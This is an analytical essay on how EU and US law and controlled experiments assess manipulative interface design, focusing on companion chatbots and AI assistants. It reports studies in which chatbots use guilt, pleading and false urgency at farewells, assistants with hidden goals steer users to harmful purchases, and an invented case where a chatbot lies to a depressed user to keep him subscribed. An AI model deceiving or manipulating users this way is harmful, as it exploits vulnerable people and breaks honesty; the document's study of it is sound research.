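Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It covers decisions unrelated to buying, such as whether to report an illegal post. But it binds only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, so a chatbot that only answers the person using it will usually fall outside it. It also excludes practices already covered by the consumer directive or by the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Like Luguri and Strahilevitz's definition, Article 25 is circular because it uses "manipulates" without defining it.

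California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy". Agreement obtained through a dark pattern does not count as consent. Under the state's regulations, intent is a factor but is not decisive. A company that learns its interface is confusing and leaves it in place can still be responsible.

The FTC enforces two broader standards under US federal law. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. A small loss can count as substantial injury if it affects enough people.

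The table compares these clauses with two more recent EU provisions, Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act and Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act.

| Clause | Purpose or effect | Actual or likely effect | Harm required | Whose choice is the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer directive | Effect | Either | None beyond the distorted decision | The average consumer, or the average member of a targeted or vulnerable group |
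| DSA, Article 25 | Either, according to its preamble | Actual, on its wording | None | Users of the platform |
| California privacy law | Effect, with intent as a factor | Actual and substantial, on its wording | None | Users of the interface |
| US deception | Effect | Likely is enough | None beyond a misleading point that matters to the choice | A reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of a targeted group |
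| US unfairness | Effect | Either | Substantial injury | Consumers, judged by what they could reasonably avoid |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Effect | Likely is enough | None | Consumers |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Either, but only through certain techniques | Harm may be actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm | The person or group whose behaviour the system distorts |

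The tests give different results for the earlier example of a companion chatbot that falsely tells a user it will forget her unless she pays EUR 5 tonight. The EU consumer directive would very probably prohibit this, since the lie concerns the product and hurries the user into buying it. It would also be deceptive under US law, and could be unfair too if thousands of users paid. The AI Act would probably not apply, because losing EUR 5 is not a significant harm.

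### What served as proof

In December 2022 Epic agreed to pay $245 million to settle an FTC case about purchases in Fortnite. According to the FTC, the game's inconsistent buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode or pressed the button next to the preview button. Because the FTC brought the case under the unfairness standard, it had to show that players incurred unwanted charges but didn't have to define a dark pattern.

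Epic had received more than a million complaints about wrongful charges, and employees had warned that "huge" numbers of users were affected. The FTC also alleged that Epic had used internal testing to make its cancellation and refund features harder to find. The complaints are strong evidence of what users would otherwise have chosen, because people seldom ask for refunds on things they meant to buy. They are weaker evidence of how many players were affected, since some parents may have complained about purchases their children made deliberately.

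The Amazon case relied on internal experiments as well as the staff messages. The FTC alleged that Amazon had tried clearer sign-up pages for Prime, found that fewer people joined, and returned to the less clear ones. This comparison comes close to measuring distorted choice, because the only planned difference between the groups is the page they saw. But it doesn't show that all the additional subscribers were misled, since the extra text on the clearer pages may have put off some people who would have been happy with Prime.

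The FTC's firmest victory before the settlement did not require a counterfactual, because it depended on the order of two steps, which anyone can check in a screen recording. A 2010 US law on online subscriptions requires sellers to disclose the terms before they take a customer's billing details. In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken this rule by collecting billing details first.

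The settlement still needed a way to identify people who had not wanted Prime. It provided automatic refunds to customers who had joined through one of the disputed pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Low use is a practical substitute for knowing what customers would have chosen without those pages, but some willing members rarely use Prime, and people who joined by accident may use the free deliveries once they discover them.

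Decisions under the DSA have relied less on user behaviour. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, the social network, EUR 120 million for three breaches. One concerned the blue checkmark, which once meant that the company had verified who was behind a notable account. X now sold it to anyone without meaningfully checking their identity, and the Commission found that this deceived users about which accounts were authentic. The Commission examined internal documents and interviewed experts during its investigation, but it did not have to count how many people had trusted a fake account. X challenged the decision in court.

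In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used confusing and unnecessary steps to discourage people from reporting illegal content. California's privacy agency had also objected to extra steps in March, when it fined the carmaker Honda $632,500, partly because visitors to its website needed two steps to refuse advertising cookies but only one to accept them. The California statute refers to autonomy, but the agency could prove this part of its case by counting steps.

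Outsiders could have collected some of this evidence by photographing Fortnite's buttons, buying a checkmark on X or counting the steps on Honda's website. But they could not have obtained Epic's complaint figures, Amazon's test results or the messages between employees. Chatbot providers hold similar evidence, since they can see how often users cancel after each version of a farewell message.

### The rule that a court annulled

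To avoid arguing each subscription case separately, the FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule in October 2024 that would have required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on procedural grounds in July 2025, days before its main provisions were to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which is required for rules that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.

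In December 2025 the FTC invited comments on a petition for a new rule. It could still use the 2010 law, which requires a "simple" way to stop recurring charges. It had sued Uber under that law in April 2025, alleging that cancelling a subscription could take up to 23 screens and 32 actions. A process that long is clearly not simple, but a company that requires five screens could argue that its process is. Under the annulled rule, an assessor could have compared the five screens with the number needed to sign up.

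### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU is attempting a much larger reform. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Fairness Act. It would repeal the 2005 directive but keep its substance, including the general clause and the clauses on misleading and aggressive practices. Because the directive takes effect through national laws, there are currently 27 versions of the rules. The regulation would apply directly, which would also allow the Commission to enforce it.

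Article 10 adds a general ban on manipulative interfaces alongside the ten-item blacklist. Traders may not design, organise or operate an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA but covers every trader with an online interface, not just platforms. The word "likely" lowers the burden of proof, since an authority could act before anyone had made a distorted choice.

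The relation between the two halves of the ban is less clear. The word "otherwise" suggests that deceiving and manipulating are simply ways of distorting economic behaviour, in which case the old test still decides every case. But an authority could also argue that manipulation is unlawful regardless of what consumers then decide. That argument would need a separate definition of "manipulate", which courts would probably have to supply.

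A company might also argue that a chatbot's sentences are not part of an interface. The general clause would help counter this argument because it applies to commercial practices. The text consolidated in September (European Union, 2026) defines these to include any "course of conduct or representation" directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. This clearly covers a message urging a user to keep a subscription, but it does not cover one urging the user to vote for a particular party unless that message is connected with selling something.

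A test based on distorted choice may be hard to apply to chatbots that buy things for their users, because a user who has delegated the shopping may not make a choice at the moment of purchase. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, explains that Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed act deal with such systems. On first use, consumers would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain kinds of contract or none. That decision would matter a great deal, and a chatbot could distort it too, perhaps by describing confirmations as a nuisance.

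The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases, and national authorities would have to be able to fine them at least 4% of their turnover in the countries concerned. The Commission's fines depend on it getting new investigative powers through a reform of cross-border enforcement that is separate from the Act (Benton, 2026, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*).

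The Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the draft, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this a short time for companies to redesign so many interfaces.

### Objections to the proposal

Scholars have mostly welcomed the Act. In assessments by Busch and colleagues for the Science Media Center Germany, Busch calls it the largest reform of European consumer law in 20 years and expects it to fit well with existing rules. Sibony and colleagues object to the Act's title because it would govern shops and doorstep sellers as well as apps.

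Albert and colleagues raised a deeper objection, to the test itself, in May 2026, before the proposal appeared. They argued that both the DSA and the consumer directive address individual decisions, while harmful design wears people down over time. They wanted the law to ban designs that systematically subject users to a company's interests, and to make the company explain itself once there are signs of an unfair practice. This criticism is especially relevant to chatbots. If a companion persuades a user over six months that her friends are unreliable, she may not have made a distorted decision on any particular evening.

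Shifting the burden of proof would address the problem of hidden evidence more directly than a new definition. If an outsider showed that a chatbot often makes false claims when users try to leave, the company would have to produce its data on what those users did next. Some of the burden would fall on honest companies, so the initial evidence would need to be reasonably strong.

Civil society groups broadly support the plan but want it to go further. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC welcomes clearer limits on companies. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that requiring regulators to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has done little to stop dark patterns, so she values the blacklist. She also worries that companies might use the off switch for addictive features as a defence against manipulation charges. EFF had also asked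 for explicit prohibitions in *Digital Fairness in the EU*, but without rules dictating how companies design their products.

Industry groups object that the Digital Fairness Act overlaps with other laws. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, expects several authorities to supervise the same practices (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape* points out that the Act affects any business that sells to consumers online, not just the largest. The introduction to Busch and colleagues' assessments notes that the DSA and the proposed KIDS Act take precedence where they overlap with the draft. That should prevent some contradictions, though a company may still need a lawyer to find out which law applies.

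CCIA Europe also criticises the draft for extending vulnerability to personal circumstances, because it fears that companies would have to monitor users to find out who is in trouble. The draft's articles on personalised advertising and pricing expressly rule out any duty to process extra data for that purpose, and the general vulnerability test would benefit from the same assurance. The concern is somewhat weaker for chatbots, because users volunteer the information and the system already uses it to compose replies.

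It also objects that a ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider could cover reminders to turn on two-step login. Legislators could prevent this absurd result by limiting the ban to choices in which the company has a commercial interest.

### Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the EU's only general clause written specifically for manipulation by AI. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission published non-binding guidelines on it the same month, and the Court of Justice has yet to interpret it. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 but did not propose changing the wording of this clause.

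An authority must establish every element of the clause. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

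An invented conversation shows how the elements apply. Daniel, who sees a therapist for depression, tells his companion chatbot that he wants to cancel his EUR 120 annual plan and spend more evenings with friends, as the therapist suggested. The chatbot answers that cancelling will erase it for good, that the therapist has never understood him the way it does, and that nine in ten people who leave come back feeling worse. In fact, the company keeps each character for a year, and the statistic is made up. Daniel renews, misses his next three appointments and becomes seriously ill.

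**Subliminal technique.** A subliminal technique influences people below the threshold of awareness, for example through images that flash by too quickly to notice. Daniel could read every word, so this element does not apply. It will rarely apply to text, although a chatbot with a voice or an animated face has more opportunities to use such techniques.

**Deceptive technique.** The claims about erasure and about other users are false, and both concern the choice Daniel was making. This is the easiest part of the case because an assessor can check the claims against the company's storage policy and records.

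**Manipulative technique.** The remark about the therapist is harder to classify because it is not clearly a factual claim. It plays on Daniel's attachment and discredits the person who advised him to go out more. The word "purposefully" seems to require that somebody intended the manipulation, but the guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training without anyone at the company intending it. On that reading, an assessor looks at what the technique is suited to achieve. A company could still argue that a single bad reply was an accident, so it would matter whether the chatbot wrote similar things to other users who tried to leave.

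The guidelines draw on the consumer directive for the element of material distortion. Daniel had said he would cancel before the reply and changed his mind afterwards, which is better evidence than most cases offer. But people often hesitate about cancelling, and he might also have renewed after a neutral reply. Nobody can know this for one person. An authority could compare many similar users who received different replies, but only the provider has enough such users.

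The harm must be significant. Paying EUR 120 would hardly qualify, but a severe relapse of depression would. The guidelines cover physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and consider how severe, lasting and reversible it is and how vulnerable the person was. One of their examples is a companion app whose human-like behaviour makes users so attached that they develop something like an addiction. The authority would still have to link the conversation to the relapse, and the company would point out that depression often returns without a chatbot's influence.

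If Daniel had renewed but kept his appointments and stayed well, the AI Act probably would not apply, even though the chatbot had written the same words. The consumer directive would still apply, because it requires no harm beyond the distorted purchase. The older directive is therefore more useful against everyday manipulation by chatbots. The AI Act's advantage is that it covers decisions that involve no purchase, such as giving up therapy.

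### Testing before release

A provider needs to find out whether its chatbot breaks the law before a user relapses, but it can check some elements of the legal test in advance much more fully than others.

| Element | Possible test before release | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal technique | Inspect sounds and images for content that people cannot consciously perceive | Seldom relevant to text |
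| Deceptive technique | Have simulated users try to cancel, then compare the chatbot's claims with the facts | Finds lies only in the situations tested |
| Manipulative technique | Have assessors compare replies with written descriptions of guilt trips, threats and similar tactics | Assessors often disagree |
| Material distortion | Give volunteers different versions at random and compare what they choose | Volunteers know they are in a study, and the stakes are low |
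| Significant harm | Estimate the risk from earlier incidents and from users' circumstances | No ethical test can produce the harm |

The test for deception takes little enough work to repeat with every update. A provider could run a thousand simulated cancellations, each with a different reason for leaving, and have a program pick out every claim about what the user would lose. Staff would then need to check each distinct claim only once. This would very likely have exposed the invented statistic in Daniel's case.

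Testing for distortion costs more because it needs human participants, but the law does not require precise measurement. If 30% of volunteers keep a paid plan after a neutral reply and 45% keep it after a reply with a false warning, the provider has good reason to think the warning changes decisions. A difference between two honest replies would be harder to interpret, since one may have explained the plan better.

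Until people use a chatbot, its provider can only predict harm. The provider can make a reasonable prediction by testing the combinations that seem most dangerous, such as a user who mentions an illness and a reply that discourages treatment. If the chatbot produces such replies, the provider does not need to know how many users would relapse before deciding to fix the problem.

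## Experiments that measure changed choices

Researchers can estimate how a suspect design changes a group's choices by running an experiment. They randomly assign people to either a neutral or a suspect version of a page or conversation, then compare the share of each group that accepts the offer. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly alike in age, income and interest in the product, so the neutral group shows approximately what the other group would have done without the suspect design. The difference between the acceptance rates is an estimate of the design's effect on the group, but it can't show what any one user would have chosen after a different reply.

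### How large an effect, and how certain

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people accept a subscription on the neutral page and 160 of 1,000 accept it on the suspect page. The effect is 6 percentage points. Luck in dividing the groups could have produced some of that difference, so researchers calculate a standard error:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 1,000) ≈ 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from about 3 points to about 9. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the true effect could be half the estimate or 50% larger than it.

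If the suspect page discouraged nobody from subscribing, about 60 of its 160 subscribers would have declined on the neutral page. The experiment can't identify those 60 people, so it could help a regulator set a fine but not decide who should get a refund. This is why the Amazon settlement relied on low use of Prime instead.

Small effects need much larger experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11% at the usual level of significance, researchers need this many people in each group:

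(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,700

Detecting a rise from 10% to 16% would require only about 490 people per group. But a one-percentage-point rise can still matter a great deal, because a shop with ten million visitors would gain 100,000 subscriptions from it. A shop that size could also run the experiment in a morning.

### Mild and aggressive pressure on a web page

In the best-known experiment on dark patterns, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) told 1,963 American adults that a partner company had enrolled them in identity-theft protection they had not asked for, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody paid anything and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

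The neutral group chose between accepting and declining. In the mild version, the page recommended accepting and offered "other options" instead of a decline button. People who chose "other options" had to select a statement saying they did not want to protect their data, and then give a reason. The aggressive version added pages about identity theft that people could not skip immediately, followed by a confusingly worded final question.

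| Version | Accepted | Effect | Share of acceptances due to the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | | |
| Mild | 25.8% | 14.5 points | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 30.6 points | 73% |

The last column assumes, as before, that the design led nobody to decline who would otherwise have accepted. On that assumption, nearly three quarters of the people who accepted the aggressive version would have declined the neutral one. Some of them may have misread the last question or given up, without changing their minds about the service.

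People with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version. The app study by Di Geronimo and colleagues found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because spotting a trick and resisting it are different skills.

Only the aggressive version made people angry, though the mild version more than doubled acceptance. A company that uses mild dark patterns can therefore expect extra sales without many extra complaints.

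Luguri and Strahilevitz also tested designs separately in a second experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best, while a message that the offer would soon expire made no measurable difference. Urgency and scarcity messages were a large share of the dark patterns found in the 2019 crawl of shopping sites, so a count of dark patterns may be a poor guide to how many choices they change. But the experiment used only one unfamiliar product, and a traveller looking at the last cheap flight home may respond differently to a countdown.

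### Consent banners in everyday browsing

Cookie banners, which ask visitors for permission to collect data, let researchers study real decisions. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the design of the banners they saw online. Hiding the options behind an extra click raised consent the most, while changes to visual elements alone had smaller effects.

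*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Midas Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar result from an earlier field experiment with only 40 participants. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Offering more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

Even without dark patterns, people in the later experiment accepted all cookies more than half of the time, so a company with a 60% consent rate might have a fair banner. Farronato and colleagues also found that larger and better-known firms got moderately more consent, so comparing different companies' rates would be misleading too. Measuring a banner's effect therefore requires comparing it with another banner on the same site.

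### The same tricks in a shop and a chat

A sales trick may work better or worse in a chatbot than on a web page. *GUI vs CUI* (Balliu, 2026) cites an experiment by Adam and Benlian in which 32% of people disclosed their email address in a chatbot-style interaction, compared with 4% on an equivalent web form. People may answer a question in a conversation because ignoring it feels ruder than leaving a box empty on a form.

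Balliu showed 22 people 16 shopping scenarios, half of them web pages and half chats. Each scenario had a manipulative and a neutral version. Participants trusted a chatbot that obstructed them or did something covertly less than a web page that did the same. Trust did not differ between the two formats when the manipulation was shaming.

Forced data collection produced the opposite result. When asked to describe anything unusual, 74% of participants mentioned it on the web page but only 25% did in the chat, where several praised it as good service. People seem less likely to notice a demand for data when it comes as a series of polite questions than when it comes as a long form.

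A small group rated mock-ups, and nobody had to hand over data or cancel anything, so the study is evidence about what people notice, not what they would have chosen. But it suggests that testers can't assume a dark pattern has the same effect in a chatbot as on a website.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a convenient moment to test a chatbot because the user has just stated a choice. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three datasets, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one. Many users close the app without saying goodbye, so the results below concern a minority of conversations, though probably the more involved ones.

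The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two people checked each reply for six manipulative tactics and agreed almost every time.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its answers, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none, so a companion app can let people leave without using these tactics.

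To measure the effect of the tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then told them to say goodbye. The companion responded with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

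| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average further messages | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
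| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The hint kept them longest, apparently through curiosity. Enjoyment explained none of the effects, which makes it harder to argue that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it does not seem to require a close bond.

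The abstract reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Hardly anyone in the neutral group wrote another message, so even a few replies produce a large multiple. The most effective tactic held people for an extra 82 seconds, which is still a lot for one sentence, especially if an app uses it every night.

Sending another message also does not always mean that someone has decided to stay. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and some were annoyed, including one who asked if the companion was threatening them. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would include all of these replies.

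People who read the hint were no more likely to want to quit the app than people who read a neutral farewell, although they rated the hint as more manipulative when asked directly. The tactic that worked best for the company caused little resentment, as with the mild dark patterns on the identity-theft page.

### Assistants with a hidden goal

Experiments on goodbyes measure only whether someone stays in the conversation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could talk people into a bad decision. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario described a person's needs and gave four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful trackers included one well over budget and one with a low initial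 price but an expensive subscription.

Participants rated the options, discussed them for at least ten turns with one of three assistants based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. The first assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option and scored points for success. The third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

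| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, purchases | Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

A hidden goal raised harmful switches by about 30 points in both settings. The abstract gives somewhat different figures for purchases (62.3% and 35.8%), which would reduce the effect there to about 27 points. The effect is large either way, and adding the list of tactics did not increase it. A company might therefore get most of the benefit of manipulation by telling its chatbot which product to sell, without specifying any tactics.

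Most participants considered the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 87% considered the assistant with only a hidden goal helpful, compared with 97.5% for the helpful assistant. Participants were more likely to mention signs of an ulterior motive when the assistant also had a list of tactics (29% compared with 13%). So the tactics made the manipulation easier to notice but not more effective.

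Each group had only about 39 people, and the decisions were hypothetical. People may take less care over an imaginary fitness tracker than over one they have to pay for. More than a quarter of the purchase decisions in the helpful assistant's group moved to a harmful option even though that assistant had no hidden goal, so a bad choice after talking to a chatbot is not enough to show manipulation.

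### Using manipulative techniques and changing minds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, which is how often a model attempts to manipulate people, from efficacy, which is how well those attempts succeed. A model can be high on one and low on the other, and benchmarks of chatbot answers measure only propensity. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

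Participants gave their opinion on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model, which had hidden instructions to do the same. For half of this group, the instructions also included using manipulative techniques, while for the other half they prohibited inventing facts or deceiving anyone.

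Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment. In the others, they could invest the bonus or give up some of it for a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants did not know this when they decided.

Akbulut and colleagues used a model judge to look for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. If each reply had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a technique, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. The techniques probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that share.

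The model instructed to manipulate used these techniques more than three times as often as the other version, but it did not change many more minds. On public policy, both versions generally influenced people more than the cards did, and they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the manipulative version was better at strengthening an opinion people already held, but not at reversing one or getting them to invest their bonus.

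Manipulation made more difference in the health experiments. The manipulative version reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the version without instructions to manipulate. The latter was also worse than the cards at strengthening a preference. Participants found the model repetitive on this subject, and the cards, which supposedly contained reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results also differed between countries, particularly between India and the other two, so a company can't safely assume that results from one market apply to others.

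The results also varied by technique. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't correct these results for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

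In both the Sabour and DeepMind trials, then, adding manipulative techniques to a model that already had a hidden goal often made little difference. Techniques can still matter, because some replies in the farewell experiment had much larger effects than others. A rate of manipulative replies should therefore be reported with an estimate of how much each kind of reply changes people's choices.

Suppose one companion chatbot pleads with users in 50 of every 100 farewells, and another hints that it has more to say in 20 of every 100. In the farewell experiment, pleading added about 26 seconds each time and hinting added about 82. The second chatbot would therefore keep people longer on average, about 16 seconds per farewell compared with 13, although it manipulates them less than half as often.

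### Honest argument changes choices too

A serious objection to all of these experiments is that honest argument also changes people's choices, so an effect is evidence of influence but not necessarily of manipulation. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking may persuade patients to quit, for example. Similarly, if a company replaces a vague description of its insurance with a clear one and sales rise by six points, the increase doesn't show that the clear description is manipulative.

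Akbulut and colleagues accept this, and call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it also counts people whom the model convinced with good reasons. In earlier experiments that they review, the amount of factual information in a chatbot's messages was one of the main things that made them persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who ran some of those experiments, found that methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An answer full of factual claims may therefore be persuasive for a good reason or a bad one, depending on whether the claims are true.

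A chatbot can also be manipulative when an experiment finds no effect on users' choices. A companion chatbot that threatens to hurt itself if the user logs off has tried to manipulate that user, even if they laugh and close the app. Akbulut and colleagues consider such an attempt a harm in itself because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. A regulator might reasonably care about both failed and successful attempts, but an experiment on choices can only measure the successful ones.

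Researchers can try to give both groups the same facts, so that any remaining difference comes from how the chatbot presents them. None of the chatbot trials quite does this. In the farewell experiment, the hint promised information that the neutral goodbye did not. A better control would have been a companion that gave that information immediately and then said goodbye. If people stayed just as long, the reason would be the content rather than the suspense.

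The neutral goodbye in that trial was also warm and final, wishing the user a calm and peaceful day, which may have encouraged people to leave. De Freitas and colleagues used a flatter one in the later experiment but did not measure how long people stayed. The "neutral" assistant in the Sabour trial also influenced people, by actively helping them towards the good option. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A group with no assistant would have separated the two effects.

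These trials mostly lack a comparison chatbot that discloses its goal of selling the subscription tracker and gives only true and relevant reasons to buy it. Comparing this chatbot with the manipulative version would separate the effect of the manipulative methods from the effect of the sales goal. The DeepMind study comes closest, because one version of its model had instructions not to deceive. But that version also concealed its goal, which already counts as manipulation on the hidden-influence account. This may partly explain why the two versions had such similar effects.

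Even a well-designed control has limits. "Nine in ten patients survive" and "one in ten patients dies" contain the same information but frighten people to different degrees, and neither is obviously neutral. A chatbot can also manipulate by leaving facts out. If researchers remove the same facts from the control to keep the two versions equal, the experiment can't measure the effect of the omission. To measure it, someone has to judge which facts a person needs for the decision and include them in the control.

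Researchers can measure regret by asking people some weeks later whether they are glad they accepted. In the earlier example, suppose 10 of the 100 subscribers in the neutral group regret subscribing, as do 40 of the 160 in the group that saw the suspect page. The suspect page then produced 60 more subscribers and 30 more people with regrets. If people who would have subscribed anyway feel the same in both groups, half of the additional subscribers regret subscribing.

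That would be a strong reason for suspicion, but people may regret a disappointing purchase just as much when the seller described it fairly. People also tend to defend choices they have made, and someone who never learns that a claim was false has no reason to regret believing it. Measuring regret is therefore a better way to detect unwanted subscriptions than successful lies.

**Choice after full disclosure.** To test whether a choice depended on deception, researchers tell participants about the false claim, missing fact or hidden goal after they choose, then let them choose again. Participants who were persuaded by a good argument should keep their choice, because a phone's long battery life is still a reason to buy it after the buyer learns that the salesman earns commission. If the choice depended on deception, many participants should reverse it.

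People may also change their answer because they think the researchers expect it. In Balliu's study, the share of participants who said after the debriefing that they had noticed the dark patterns was about 27 percentage points too high. To allow for this, researchers could give the neutral group an equally detailed explanation of what it had seen. Suppose acceptance then falls from 160 to 110 in the suspect group and from 100 to 95 in the neutral group. Receiving an explanation seems to account for about five of the suspect group's 50 reversals, which leaves about 45 of its 60 additional acceptances that depended on concealment.

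This would be fairly easy to add. Both Sabour et al. and Akbulut et al. explained the deception to participants, but only after the last measurement. One more question after that explanation would have shown how many people still wanted the harmful tracker or the supplement.

**Harm relative to stated goals.** Disclosure works less well against pressure, because people can recognise pressure and still give in to it. Comparing the choice with what the person had said they wanted helps in these cases. Most participants who kept talking after the goodbye were still saying that they wanted to leave, which is better evidence of pressure than the extra seconds they spent in the conversation.

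The Sabour trial applied a similar standard to purchases by stating a budget and a list of requirements in advance. An assistant that steers someone to a tracker above that budget acts against the goals it was given, whatever the researchers think of the tracker. The emotional scenarios are less clear, because the researchers decided which way of coping was best. Some people might sensibly prefer, for example, to let a quarrel with a friend cool down for a week.

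People also revise their goals for good reasons. A customer who asks for the cheapest car seat may change their mind after learning that it failed a crash test. A chatbot could also manipulate someone towards their own goal, such as by inventing a frightening statistic to help them stop smoking. Comparing the person's choice with their stated goal would miss this manipulation, but asking them to choose again after disclosure might reveal it. The two tests work best together, since a second choice after disclosure is better at exposing tricks and a comparison with stated goals is better at exposing pressure.

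### Ethical limits and simulated users

Researchers can't ethically test the cases that matter most. Akbulut and colleagues rule out causing real harm, so they use small sums and invented products as stand-ins. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with reported mental or physical health conditions. That was the right decision, but it means the trial can't show how a manipulative assistant affects someone with depression, who may be more easily influenced and has more to lose.

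Even a mild experiment can upset people. After the farewell trial, participants discussed it on Reddit, and one wrote that the companion reminded them of a former partner who had threatened suicide. For studying long-term effects such as dependence, removing the suspect behaviour for some existing users is still easier to justify than exposing people to it.

Testers can avoid these problems by replacing the participants with language models that play users. This makes sense for measuring how often a chatbot manipulates. The audit of companion apps ran 1,200 conversations without real users, and each needed only four ordinary exchanges and a goodbye. A simulated user can also claim to be recently bereaved or deeply in debt without putting anyone at risk.

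Simulated users can distort even a simple count of how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic conversations on public policy and found that the model used these techniques more often than it did with real people, whether or not it was instructed to manipulate. They think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones.

Using simulated users to measure changed choices is much riskier. A language model can generate a response saying it will keep a subscription, but it has no money or time to lose. Its response is a prediction of what a person would write, and may reflect how people behave in stories more than how they make real purchases.

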